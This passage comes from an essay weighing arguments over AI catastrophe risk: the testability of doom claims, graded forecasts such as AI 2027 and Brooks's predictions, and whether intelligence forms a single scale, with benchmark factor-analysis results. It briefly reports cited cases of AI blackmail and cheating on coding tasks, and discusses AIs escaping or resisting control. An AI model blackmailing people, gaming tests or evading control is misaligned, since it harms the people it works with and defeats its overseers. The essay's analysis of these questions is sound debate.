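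Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), of Mechanize, make a more careful case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that makes predictions about existing AI systems, and say it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. They consider a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable". They call the book's method closer to theology than science, and distinguish this from simply being wrong, as belief in a flat Earth is wrong but at least comes from observation.

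Most of Barnett and colleagues' essay is about AI's goals rather than its power. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is very weak evidence about its goals, because developers trained it repeatedly until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could dismiss anyone's friendliness this way. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be plotting to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

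The cookie example shows where Barnett and colleagues disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. If a friendly AI and a hostile AI with the same training would each give a polite answer 99 times in 100, even a million polite answers leave the odds between them unchanged. We start with very low odds that a coworker is a poisoner because we know a lot about coworkers. Barnett and colleagues start with similarly low odds that an AI is hostile. Yudkowsky and Soares start with high odds because they think most goals that would make an AI behave well now would lead to disaster if it pursued them with great power. Ordinary politeness can't settle this, but AIs' behaviour in situations where a friendly one and a hostile one would act differently could help. Barnett and colleagues think we already have some of this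 evidence, since people keep giving AIs new tools in circumstances their training never covered and rarely, if ever, catch them plotting to kill everyone.

The Mechanize essay objects that the theory can't be tested but also offers evidence against it, which is inconsistent because evidence can't count against a theory that rules nothing out. Barnett and colleagues say the theory would "most naturally predict" such plots, and they count the absence of plots against it. They also argue that six kinds of bad behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares cite as signs of alien drives, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and cheating on coding tasks, all look human. I think their real complaint is about how Yudkowsky and Soares defend the theory, because they say the pair explain new evidence after the fact and never make clear predictions.

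A reader who replied to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the idea that only empirical evidence should count. That isn't quite fair, because Barnett and colleagues spend a whole section on the theory. They argue that natural selection shaped our motives only indirectly, through the genome, while AI training directly adjusts every connection in the network, so evolution is a poor guide to what training will produce.

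### Forecasts that nobody can test yet

If we don't know what a future AI will be like, we don't know that it will be safe. Brooks calls the properties of AGI "completely unknown", but earlier in the same essay he discusses the story of a machine that turns the world into paper clips, and says that no program could ever be smart enough to subvert human society without understanding the trouble it was causing people. He may be right, but he can't know that about a machine whose properties are completely unknown. The machine in the story might also understand the trouble and not care. Andreessen's essay opens with the claim that AI "will not destroy the world", and it is hard to think of anything short of that destruction that would falsify it.

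Some proponents conclude that the charge of untestability applies equally to both sides. If two people expect the same events until the final catastrophe, nothing that happens before it can favour one over the other, so neither can accuse only the other of making untestable claims. This is correct, but it leaves out that a prediction without a date is harder to refute. If people are still alive after 2050, "AI will kill everyone by 2050" is false, while a defender of "AI will kill everyone once it is powerful enough" can still say that AI isn't powerful enough yet.

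It can also be reasonable to rely on a forecast before anyone can test it. The Los Alamos physicists relied on their calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown in a new type of reactor by combining the failure rates of its pumps and valves. Barnett and colleagues accept the principle, since they say a prediction is credible if it follows from a theory supported by evidence.

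The quality of such a forecast depends on how well its parts have been tested. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts P(doom), the probability that AI wipes out humanity, with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who studied parish death records in 1662. Graunt calculated that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six, and anyone with the same records could check his sums. No comparable records exist for AI catastrophes, so an estimate of P(doom) has to combine judgements about the steps of the argument. Nobody has measured the rate at which greater intelligence turns into control of the world.

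It is reasonable to warn that AI might cause a catastrophe, even though nobody can test this yet. Near-certainty in either direction is much harder to justify when nobody can check the claim. The testability objection is therefore stronger against the claim in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* than against an estimate that the risk is one in twenty.

### The record so far

People on both sides have made forecasts with dates, and some of those dates have passed. AI 2027 is a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain has an AI that takes over coding in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). For each quantity, they estimated the actual pace of change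 as a percentage of the scenario's pace. The overall figure was about 65%.

| Measure | AI 2027 forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annualized revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion as of October 2025 (OpenAI) |
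| Leading company's head start | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The biggest miss in the table is the coding test. The best score was 72% when the forecasters wrote, and they expected it to rise by 13 points, but it rose by 2.5. They also admitted that a graph they had shared of METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks AI can complete, contained an error. Progress ran at 66% of the pace in the faulty graph and 104% of the pace in a central run of their actual model.

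The authors graded their own predictions, which is a reason for some caution, but they rejected a method that would have given them a higher score. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75%, or 84% using the median. They decided against it because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. Some of the wording was still too vague to grade. In the scenario, companies would "frequently" update their models, which one reader had taken to mean every day or every week.

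How much AI speeds up AI research is the most important quantity for an intelligence explosion and one of the hardest to measure. A randomized trial by METR found that AI tools made open-source developers slower, whereas Anthropic's technical staff, in a company survey, gave a median estimate of a twofold speed-up in coding. Progress on this measure was well behind the pace AI 2027 had forecast, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, as someone from the AI 2027 side later explained in the comments at Second Thoughts. By the time of that exchange, revenue had moved even further ahead of the forecast.

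Because the authors had written down numbers, they could use the grading to correct their forecast. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that the predictions had "held up pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall. He had predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and that somebody had already published the key ideas. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, fit that description well, but he had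 "no idea" that it would be language models, and he says he was lucky with the date.

He also got some things wrong. He expected a conversational agent that could keep track of long-term context to be in use in 2025, which he now says was too optimistic. He also predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and that none would carry a package from the van to inside the front door. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (mid-2026), he scored both predictions as correct ahead of time because he saw no sign of either kind of robot.

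Many of Brooks's predictions have the form "no earlier than", which makes them easier to get right. If he says something won't happen before 2028 and it never happens, he is correct. He is open about this, and says he now expects to check off two predictions about people on Mars as "having been not wrong". The predictions are still falsifiable, because an early arrival would refute them. But the ones closest to the dispute about superintelligence are the hardest to judge. For example, he doesn't expect any robot before 2050 to have a real idea of its own existence, or of ours, of the kind a six-year-old has of humans, and I don't know what test he would accept.

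Brooks also wrote in his 2017 essay that no program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a new student could after a month of their first programming class. He offered this as evidence that AI was a long way from writing better AI systems than people do. Later progress can't prove the remark false, because it described AI in 2017, but the gap has since shrunk a great deal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May. That is Anthropic's own count, and it measures code written rather than understanding or research. In his January scorecard, Brooks credited coding assistants with "real progress" in a field he called high-impact but narrow.

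Other skeptics have started to put dates on their views. In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a critic of AI 2027 predicts that nothing particularly scary will have happened by the end of 2027 and that AI still won't be "meaningfully self-improving". He published the predictions because he wanted to gloat that Christmas and realized it wouldn't count unless they were on record. People could disagree about whether the second prediction came true, because "meaningfully" is open to interpretation.

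### Why these forecasts don't test the catastrophe

These forecasts are about how capable AI becomes and how quickly, which bears on the first two steps of the risk argument. Even if every one came true, that wouldn't show that AI will cause a catastrophe, because a very capable machine might be unable to take control or might not try to.

People can agree about benchmark scores and still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* makes this point about forecasts of when AI will match people in all areas. Some forecasters expect that to take a long time because they expect slow progress on benchmarks. Others expect fast progress on benchmarks but don't think benchmarks tell us much about how close AI is to human level. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, so a new record score may do very little to resolve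 their disagreement.

Predictions about an AI's goals are even harder to grade. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that nobody can grade the prediction that a model was aligned until something goes seriously wrong. The commenter said that calling a model "aligned" is only a claim until researchers have a good way to measure alignment.

Yudkowsky and Soares think there is a deeper obstacle, which is that engineers can test their ideas only before an AI is able to kill us all. In their view, engineers can learn little about an AI that could escape by watching a weaker one do as it's told, or try to escape and fail. So the quiet years would look much the same whether or not a catastrophe followed.

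Barnett and colleagues reply that there are many levels of power between a powerless machine and one that can take over the world. They give the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't conquer anyone. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage, in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others. If this is right, people will be able to use real machines to test smaller versions of the claim that intelligence brings power, well before any machine can take over the world.

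## The charge that intelligence has no single scale

Testing whether more intelligence brings more power requires a way to tell which of two systems is more intelligent. Kelly's first heresy is that nobody can do this for a machine and a person, because intelligence is not a single dimension. In his essay on The Technium, he traces the mistaken idea of a single scale to a graph in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which places intelligence on a line running from a small animal up to a genius. Kelly argues that picturing intelligence this way, like loudness in decibels, makes it easy to imagine it rising far past the human level.

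Kelly thinks the graph repeats an old error in biology. Before Darwin, people arranged living things on a ladder with humans at the top, and many still think of evolution as a climb from fish to reptiles to mammals to humans. Kelly prefers a circular family tree that the biologist David Hillis drew from DNA. The earliest life forms are at the centre, the branches run outward with time, and every living species is on the rim, including cockroaches, bacteria and humans. Kelly calls them all equally evolved because each comes from a line that has reproduced without a break for three billion years.

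Kelly may be right that no living species is more evolved than another, but that doesn't settle much about intelligence. Cheetahs and tortoises are equally evolved in his sense, and cheetahs still run faster. His better evidence is that zoologists have many measures for many kinds of animal thinking, but no single measure that would rank an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, though its other mental abilities are weaker than ours. Calculators and search engines also exceed us in some ways and not in others. Kelly therefore expects future AIs to be different from us rather than smarter, just as a plane with propellers and fixed wings flies in a way no animal does.

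Kelly's second heresy is that human minds are not general-purpose and AIs won't be either. Our intelligence evolved to keep one species alive on one planet, and Kelly places it in a corner of the space of possible minds. He adds the engineering rule that no design can be the best at everything, because improving it in one respect makes it worse in another. A Swiss army knife, for example, does many jobs but none of them very well. He expects a specialist to outperform a "do everything" mind at each thing it does.

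Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He also predicts that AIs will exceed us in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". The two claims need different kinds of evidence, because the first is about what words can mean and the second is about what engineers can build.

### Smarter without a scale

Suppose that intelligence consists of skill at three tasks, each marked out of ten. The scores here are invented.

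| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| System A | 9 | 9 | 2 | 6.67 | 4.8 |
| System B | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7.6 |

System A counts as smarter than the human if task 3 carries less than three-sevenths of the total weight, and as less smart if it carries more. The scores don't determine which weight is correct. Kelly is right about pairs like this one, and today's AI systems, which beat us easily at some things and fail at others, look a lot like A.

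System B beats the human under every weighting because it is better at all three tasks. This is dominance: being at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. We can establish it by checking who did better at each task, without a total score or any way to compare a point on task 1 with a point on task 3. So "smarter than humans" has a clear meaning when applied to B, even though intelligence in this example has three dimensions and no single scale.

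*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses baseball to show that one person can be far better than another at something that requires several skills. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power, among other skills. Every major league centre fielder is vastly better at it than the post's author because they are far better at each of these skills. He also observes that all five of Kelly's heresies could be true and a superintelligence could still exist, since it would only have to outperform us. He expects machines to overtake us in one dimension after another, with no single moment when they become smarter.

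Kelly's own essay contains an example of dominance. He lists more than twenty kinds of mind that would be superior to ours in some way, and the first is "a mind like a human mind, just faster in answering". Such a mind could do whatever a human mind does, but faster. He also lists a mind that can create a greater mind, which can create a greater one in turn. This is Good's ultraintelligent machine, which Kelly presents as one possibility among many.

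Kelly's prediction that no single entity will do everything better than we do is empirical. It makes sense only if we know what doing everything better would involve, so he can't combine it with the claim that "smarter than humans" means nothing. His evidence is that after two hundred years of industry, machines as a class can beat a person at any physical feat, but no one machine can beat an average person at all of them. This is a reasonable precedent, but it gives little reassurance about the risk. An army facing tanks, aircraft and radar isn't helped by the fact that no one machine does the work of all three. Kelly himself expects AIs to be "societies" of many kinds of thinking, and a program that handed each job to the right specialist would count as one system for most purposes.

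A reader of the Princeton post raised a better objection. We can identify and measure the skills that make a good centre fielder, but we are less able to do this for intelligence. This matters because B stops dominating the human if we add a single task at which the human does better, such as a fourth task where B scores 5 and the human scores 6. A longer list of tasks is more likely to include such an exception, and humans don't dominate squirrels across every conceivable mental task.

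But people decide whether the squirrels' wood stays standing, and the squirrels' memory for acorns doesn't affect that decision. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows such exceptions, because it requires superiority only in "virtually all domains of interest". MIRI, replying to Davis, likewise said that any kinds of intelligence missing from Bostrom's list of superpowers presumably matter less economically and strategically. A proponent's argument therefore requires a machine that is better than us at the tasks that matter for gaining and keeping power. Which tasks those are depends on facts about the world, so a better measure of intelligence wouldn't be enough to identify them.

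### No free lunch

In his 2017 essay, Chollet wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence" and cited a mathematical theorem in support. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known version of this "no free lunch" theorem in the 1990s. It concerns methods that search for a good solution by trying one candidate after another without repeating any. Let f be the problem, m the number of candidates tried, d the list of results, and a₁ and a₂ any two search methods. Then

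Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sum covers every possible problem f, from a finite set of candidates to a finite set of results. In words, if all possible problems count equally, any given list of results is just as likely with one method as with the other. A method that does better than average on some problems must do worse on others.

For example, two coin flips have four possible sequences: HH, HT, TH and TT. Someone who sees the first flip and predicts that the second will match it is right for HH and TT, while someone who predicts the opposite is right for HT and TH. Any other rule for predicting the second flip is also right for two of the four sequences.

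Chollet concluded that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. He argued that octopuses and humans are each good at the problem of being what they are. He doubted that a newly made human brain placed in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea would survive more than a few days. He also cited feral children, who grow up without human culture and, on his account, never develop human intelligence. In his view, proponents imagine a brain in a jar that can become arbitrarily intelligent whatever its situation.

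Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI quotes Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and its use here "not a promising sign". The theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, but the real world is not a uniform draw from all possible problems. If all sequences of coin flips were equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would tell you nothing about the next flip, but in our world they would give you strong reason to expect heads again.

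Yudkowsky then describes several ways of predicting a coin. One person always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal if the coin happens to have exactly that bias. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which after M heads and N tails gives heads a probability of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, for example, the rule gives heads a chance of five in six. For the coin with the 73% bias, Laplace's rule predicts almost as well as the fixed guess within a couple of hundred flips, and it also works for coins with any other bias. Given the sequence HTTHTTHTTHTT, Laplace's rule settles near a one-third chance of heads, while a person sees the pattern and predicts each flip with near certainty. The fixed guess, Laplace's rule and the person run roughly from least to most general. The more general predictors also do almost as well when there is no pattern to find. For a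 fair coin, for instance, Laplace's rule soon settles near 50%.

Yudkowsky answers the octopus example in a similar way. The part of the brain that controls our limbs may well be unable to run eight arms, but people at a console could learn to steer a robot octopus, just as they learned to drive cars and fly planes. People have also walked on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived. On feral children, he points out that human children have always grown up among other people, so evolution had no reason to produce a brain that could develop without them. It doesn't follow that an engineer couldn't design one.

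I think Yudkowsky is right about the theorem. His ordering shows that generality comes in degrees and that humans have more of it than octopuses. It doesn't show how much more a machine could have, because the only predictor he places above humans is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no actual computer could run.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made a more careful version of the argument in July 2017 and later republished it in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He accepts that the theorem doesn't account for how likely each problem is, and relies on a looser "No Free Lunch principle" that adapting an organism or a network to one thing handicaps it at another. He imagines a "superorganism" that is fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now. It would have to withstand heat better than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, be hardier than a tardigrade and hunt better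 than a pack of orcas. He thinks such a creature can be defined but not built, and that the same is true of a single mind that plays perfect Go, bluffs at poker, factors enormous numbers and plans world domination.

Hoel's principle is more plausible than the theorem as a guide to real machines, because engineers do face trade-offs. But he requires his superorganism to beat the best specialist in every environment, whereas a superintelligence only has to beat us. Suppose trade-offs prevent any system in the three-task example from scoring more than 24 points in total. System B, with 9, 8 and 7, has reached that limit and can't improve at one task without getting worse at another. It still beats the human, who has only 18 points, at all three. Trade-offs would keep machines from overtaking us only if we were already at the limit. One of Hoel's readers pointed out that humans outdo lizards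 at a huge variety of problems in spite of any trade-offs, and that software can rearrange itself for the task at hand, which an orca can't.

Hoel has since added an update to the essay. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible, but he admits that single AI agents can now do well at multiple tasks and says he expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime. This is a large concession, because in 2017 he counted the difficulty of getting a network trained on one task to perform well on another as "implicit proof" of his principle.

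Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had much the same argument in public in December 2025. LeCun said that general intelligence doesn't exist and that human intelligence is highly specialized. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but said that a brain can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that they disagreed largely about vocabulary, because he objected to calling human-level ability "general".

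Hassabis's distinction between universal and general intelligence is useful. The theorem rules out a universal intelligence that beats chance across all possible problems, but the risk argument requires only a general one that can handle a broad range of real problems. His appeal to what a brain could learn in principle is weaker. As Kelly had already explained, all computation is equivalent if you ignore time and memory, but no real computer has unlimited amounts of either. A person with endless paper could calculate a weather forecast by hand, but would finish too late for it to be useful.

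### A single number for intelligence

It is possible to define a single scale of intelligence. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did so in 2007 with a measure they called universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning anything that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and Legg and Hutter limit this total to at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and that keeps rewards within the limit. The agent's intelligence is therefore its average success across these environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

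The measure gives every agent a score, so a skeptic can't say a scalar measure of intelligence is impossible. But the weighting counts simple environments more than complicated ones, and somebody who cares about surgery or diplomacy may disagree with that. The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. Switching languages can change the lengths of the descriptions by up to a fixed number of bits, and each bit doubles or halves a weight, so two agents with close scores could change places. No general method can compute K, so nobody can calculate the exact score. The measure also ignores how long the agent takes to think, which matters a great deal to anyone competing with it.

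Hoel argues that Einstein and every other human would score rather badly, because humans are bad at most possible problems, such as finding the two pixels of identical colour on a television screen. That is a strange result for a measure of intelligence, although it depends on how much weight such problems receive. Legg and Hutter's formula is a weighted average like the ones in the table, but with infinitely many tasks. It would give System A a definite rank only once the weights were chosen. Comparisons based on dominance are safer, because an agent that is at least as good as another in every environment and better in one gets the higher score whichever language we use to set the weights.

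### What an intelligence explosion needs

We can use dominance to show that one machine is smarter than another, but not by how much. This is a problem for the intelligence explosion argument, because a claim about rapid growth needs a quantity that grows. Davis raised this problem in his review of Bostrom's book, which uses differential equations that treat intelligence as having "a well-defined, one-dimensional value". He anticipated the defense that this is a simplification, and replied that the argument depends on it. Without it, he argued, the case for a quick move from human to superhuman intelligence becomes much weaker.

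Davis accepted that some relevant quantities are one-dimensional, such as processing speed, brain size and memory. But he argued that we don't know how they relate to intelligence, and that we have no useful measure or even definition of intelligence that works across animals. He agreed with Yudkowsky that the difference between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the difference between a man and a mouse, but denied that AI must therefore take much longer to get from mouse to man than from an average man to Einstein. An engineer can't judge from the distance between two points on a graph how much work it will take to get from one to the other. We also know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the thinking all people share, because minds like his are rare.

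MIRI replied that Bostrom doesn't need to treat intelligence as a single dimension. He says that his equations are only illustrative, and that a mind's abilities could be represented as a surface in a space of many dimensions. MIRI preferred a version of the argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that doesn't mention intelligence at all. Chalmers suggests that we may build systems that are better at programming than we are, and that those systems may build systems that are better still. If programming ability correlates with various reasoning abilities, those abilities should grow explosively too, unless something prevents it.

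Chalmers's version is clearer about what would have to happen. Improvements in programming would have to keep making further improvements easier, and other abilities would have to improve too. MIRI listed both as open questions. If programming ability improved much faster than other abilities, the result would be a superhuman programmer with an ordinary grasp of physics and people. Such a system might be dangerous, but it wouldn't be the kind Bostrom describes.

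Davis's objection is weakest against the claim about speed, because speed can be measured on a single scale. Davis said that running faster only saves time, since a slower machine could do the same work if people waited longer. MIRI answered that saving time is what worries Bostrom. A researcher who thinks a million times faster than a human would get through about 115 years of thinking in an hour. We can see that this is an advantage without a theory of intelligence.

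The economist Robin Hanson doubted that the growth would spread across abilities. In "The Betterness Explosion", a 2011 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compared a general theory of intelligence to a general theory of "betterness". A critic in the comments said this implied that a single mechanism would have to lie behind better tea, cars, planets and girlfriends, so that adjusting it improved them all. In a reply that the critic quotes, Hanson said that theories of betterness can exist but "are unlikely to add great power". The critic thought the comparison was ridiculous because different mental abilities might well share a mechanism, while nobody has any reason to expect that of tea and cars.

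Hanson later wrote that he had always found it plausible that machines would eventually be better than people at nearly all mental tasks. But he thinks of a mind as a large collection of separate parts, each of which somebody has to improve, so he doubts that one project could suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else. The dispute is therefore about whether different mental abilities have common causes.

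Scott Alexander defends the concept of intelligence by comparing it to strength in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, meaning he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and gripping things. We use one word for all of these abilities because they usually go together. Whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer, since one might box better and the other lift more. Likewise, Einstein is smarter than a toddler, but asking whether he was smarter than Beethoven may be pointless. If grip strength turned out to have nothing to do with arm strength or winning fights, we ought to give up the word "strength", and Alexander would apply the same test to "intelligence".

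Alexander also describes a "strength explosion". Somebody locks steroids in a box with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can use the steroids to become stronger still. Nobody needs an exact definition of strength to follow this, and he says the same of an intelligence explosion. He claims only that the idea makes sense, not that an explosion will happen.

His reply to someone like Hanson comes from the history of AI. Experts used to mock the belief in a general "intelligence" that could solve problems nobody had studied in detail. To them, it was like thinking that horsepower was an ingredient that could replace a car's pistons and spark plugs. OpenAI then trained larger networks on more data and got systems that were better at many tasks at once. GPT-4 beats GPT-2 at both the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college entrance test. The computer scientist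 Richard Sutton used the name "Bitter Lesson" for the finding that adding computing power and data works better than building in what experts know.

More computing power and data have improved translation, programming and arithmetic, while no single ingredient improves tea, cars and planets together. This is fairly good evidence against Hanson's comparison. But some abilities may not improve, and those that do may improve at different rates. We can only find out by testing them.

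The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with part of Chollet's essay but not with its conclusion. He expected that there would soon be an algorithm with an IQ of 300, or whatever the maximum is, but didn't think this would matter much, because intelligence alone has rarely made individuals influential. Bostrom is just as doubtful about such scores. In a passage MIRI quotes, he imagines an AI with an IQ of 6,455 and says we would have no idea what it could do, since it might be good at little except IQ tests. Barak disagrees with Chollet about progress. He thinks science has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make better tools, and he expects this to continue. He would rather talk about algorithms than "intelligence", but still sees a "nontrivial chance" that we will create a technology that destroys us, so it is possible to reject a single scale of intelligence and still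 worry about the risk.

### Strange intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, is the most thorough recent case against the single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. They conclude that any single score is arbitrary, because there are a great many possible goals and environments and no correct way to sort and weight them. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another that is about as plausible would give a very different number.

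Critics make the same complaint about "human-level" intelligence, which proponents often treat as a milestone. People keep moving that milestone, as they did with chess, which seemed like a high point of human thought until machines mastered it. Using humans as the standard also favours whatever our species happens to be good at. We acquire language easily, but we have small working memories and do arithmetic slowly, and nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea or inside a star.

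Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a mind "familiar" to the extent that it works like ours and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. They expect AI to remain strange, with superhuman ability in some areas and mistakes in others that few humans would make. Their example is image recognition, where researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that classified the original correctly will get the altered one wrong. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that humans don't notice, whereas critics had taken the errors as proof that the programs understood nothing. Nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence because they fall for optical illusions.

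The argument against a single correct score is convincing, and it applies to proponents who draw one curve that rises through "human level" to superintelligence. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, if intelligences have no linear order, then intelligence can't be the quantity that grows exponentially on such a graph. But they also say that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", which ranks them without a single scale. When all the plausible measures give the same ranking, it doesn't matter which one is correct. Humans are currently broader than a chess program on all of them, and some machine could one day be broader than humans on all of them.

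Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this is unlikely. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as our brains differ in design from AI systems. Like Kelly's, their prediction is empirical, and it could hold even if machines beat us at everything that matters for power. They still see a danger, and take up the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that we could be caught off guard if we expect AI to act just like us before it becomes superintelligent. A strange intelligence might never go through that stage, and might still make silly mistakes when it became dangerous.

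## What test scores show about a single scale

Scott Alexander would give up the word "intelligence" if the abilities it covers turned out not to be correlated. Researchers can check this for AI systems because developers and outside groups test each new model on many of the same benchmarks (standard sets of scored problems). If the models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, the abilities are correlated.

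In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single "general intelligence" explained this. Later psychologists summarized test scores with the first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the largest share of the differences between test-takers. In people, that share is typically 40 to 60%, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

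A formula shows where such a percentage comes from. Rescale every test so that its scores have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. Suppose that there are p tests and that every pair has the same correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means in perfect step. The best weighted sum then gives every test the same weight, and the first component's share of the total variance is

share = (1 + (p − 1)r) / p

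The total variance is p, because each test contributes 1. Statisticians require the squares of the weights to add up to 1, so each weight is 1/√p. The unweighted sum of the scores has a variance of p, plus r for each of the p(p − 1) ordered pairs of tests. Multiplying this by the squared weight, 1/p, gives the variance of the weighted sum, 1 + (p − 1)r.

If every pair among ten tests correlates at 0.7, the first component accounts for 7.3/10, or 73%, of the variance in scores. If the tests were unrelated, it would account for 10%. The 73% figure follows from the correlations alone, so it isn't separate evidence of a dominant ability, and whatever explains the correlations also explains the component.

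### Studies of language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models, many of them versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and they concluded that the models' abilities were "not monolithic". Three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, together accounted for 82% of the variance in scores. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict text worse, a trade-off of the sort Kelly and Hoel would expect. With so few models, the statistical fit was poor.

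The same data must contain a large first component. With 27 tests and an average correlation of 0.56, an equally weighted sum of the scores accounts for 58% of the variance, and the first component must account for at least as much. A statistician can describe the same correlated scores with one large component or with several correlated factors, so the number of abilities a study reports depends partly on the method.

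Most later studies report one large component. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used the leading components to predict how models would do on more complex tasks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Kearns summarizes their results and those of David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who analysed a public leaderboard of open models in 2024. Kearns took his own data from a later version of that leaderboard. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) both use scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, so their similar results are not independent confirmation.

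Some of these studies use factor analysis, which excludes the variance unique to each test. The table marks the figures that refer only to shared variance.

| Study | Models | Tests | Largest component or factor | After adjusting for model size or release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | About 80% | – |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | – |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variance | Two factors with 41% and 36% of shared variance (size) |
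| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | – |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 77% (date) |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79%, or 75% of shared variance | 60% of shared variance (date) |

Two other analyses found that a single factor explains somewhat less of the variance in scores. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a first factor that explains almost 70% of the variance, and up to three components larger than chance would produce. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), the first component explains about half the variance, though the analysis had to estimate many missing scores. That component's weights are all positive, so a higher score on any benchmark raises a model's score on the component.

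*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme ways to model such data. At one extreme, every benchmark measures an unrelated ability, and at the other, a single ability accounts for everything the scores have in common. The correlations rule out complete independence but are consistent with a range of possibilities between the extremes. Zhu tried to predict AI models' scores on each of four benchmarks of professional work and tool use from their scores on the other eleven. A single average explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors predicted better than the average with the best-fitting linear methods, but worse with methods based on decision trees. A single number therefore seems to lose only a little information.

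All these percentages describe differences among models. If every model fails a task, the scores on that task don't vary, so they can't affect the component. For example, Zhu's 79% would be the same even if none of the language models could tie a shoelace.

### Why the scores rise together

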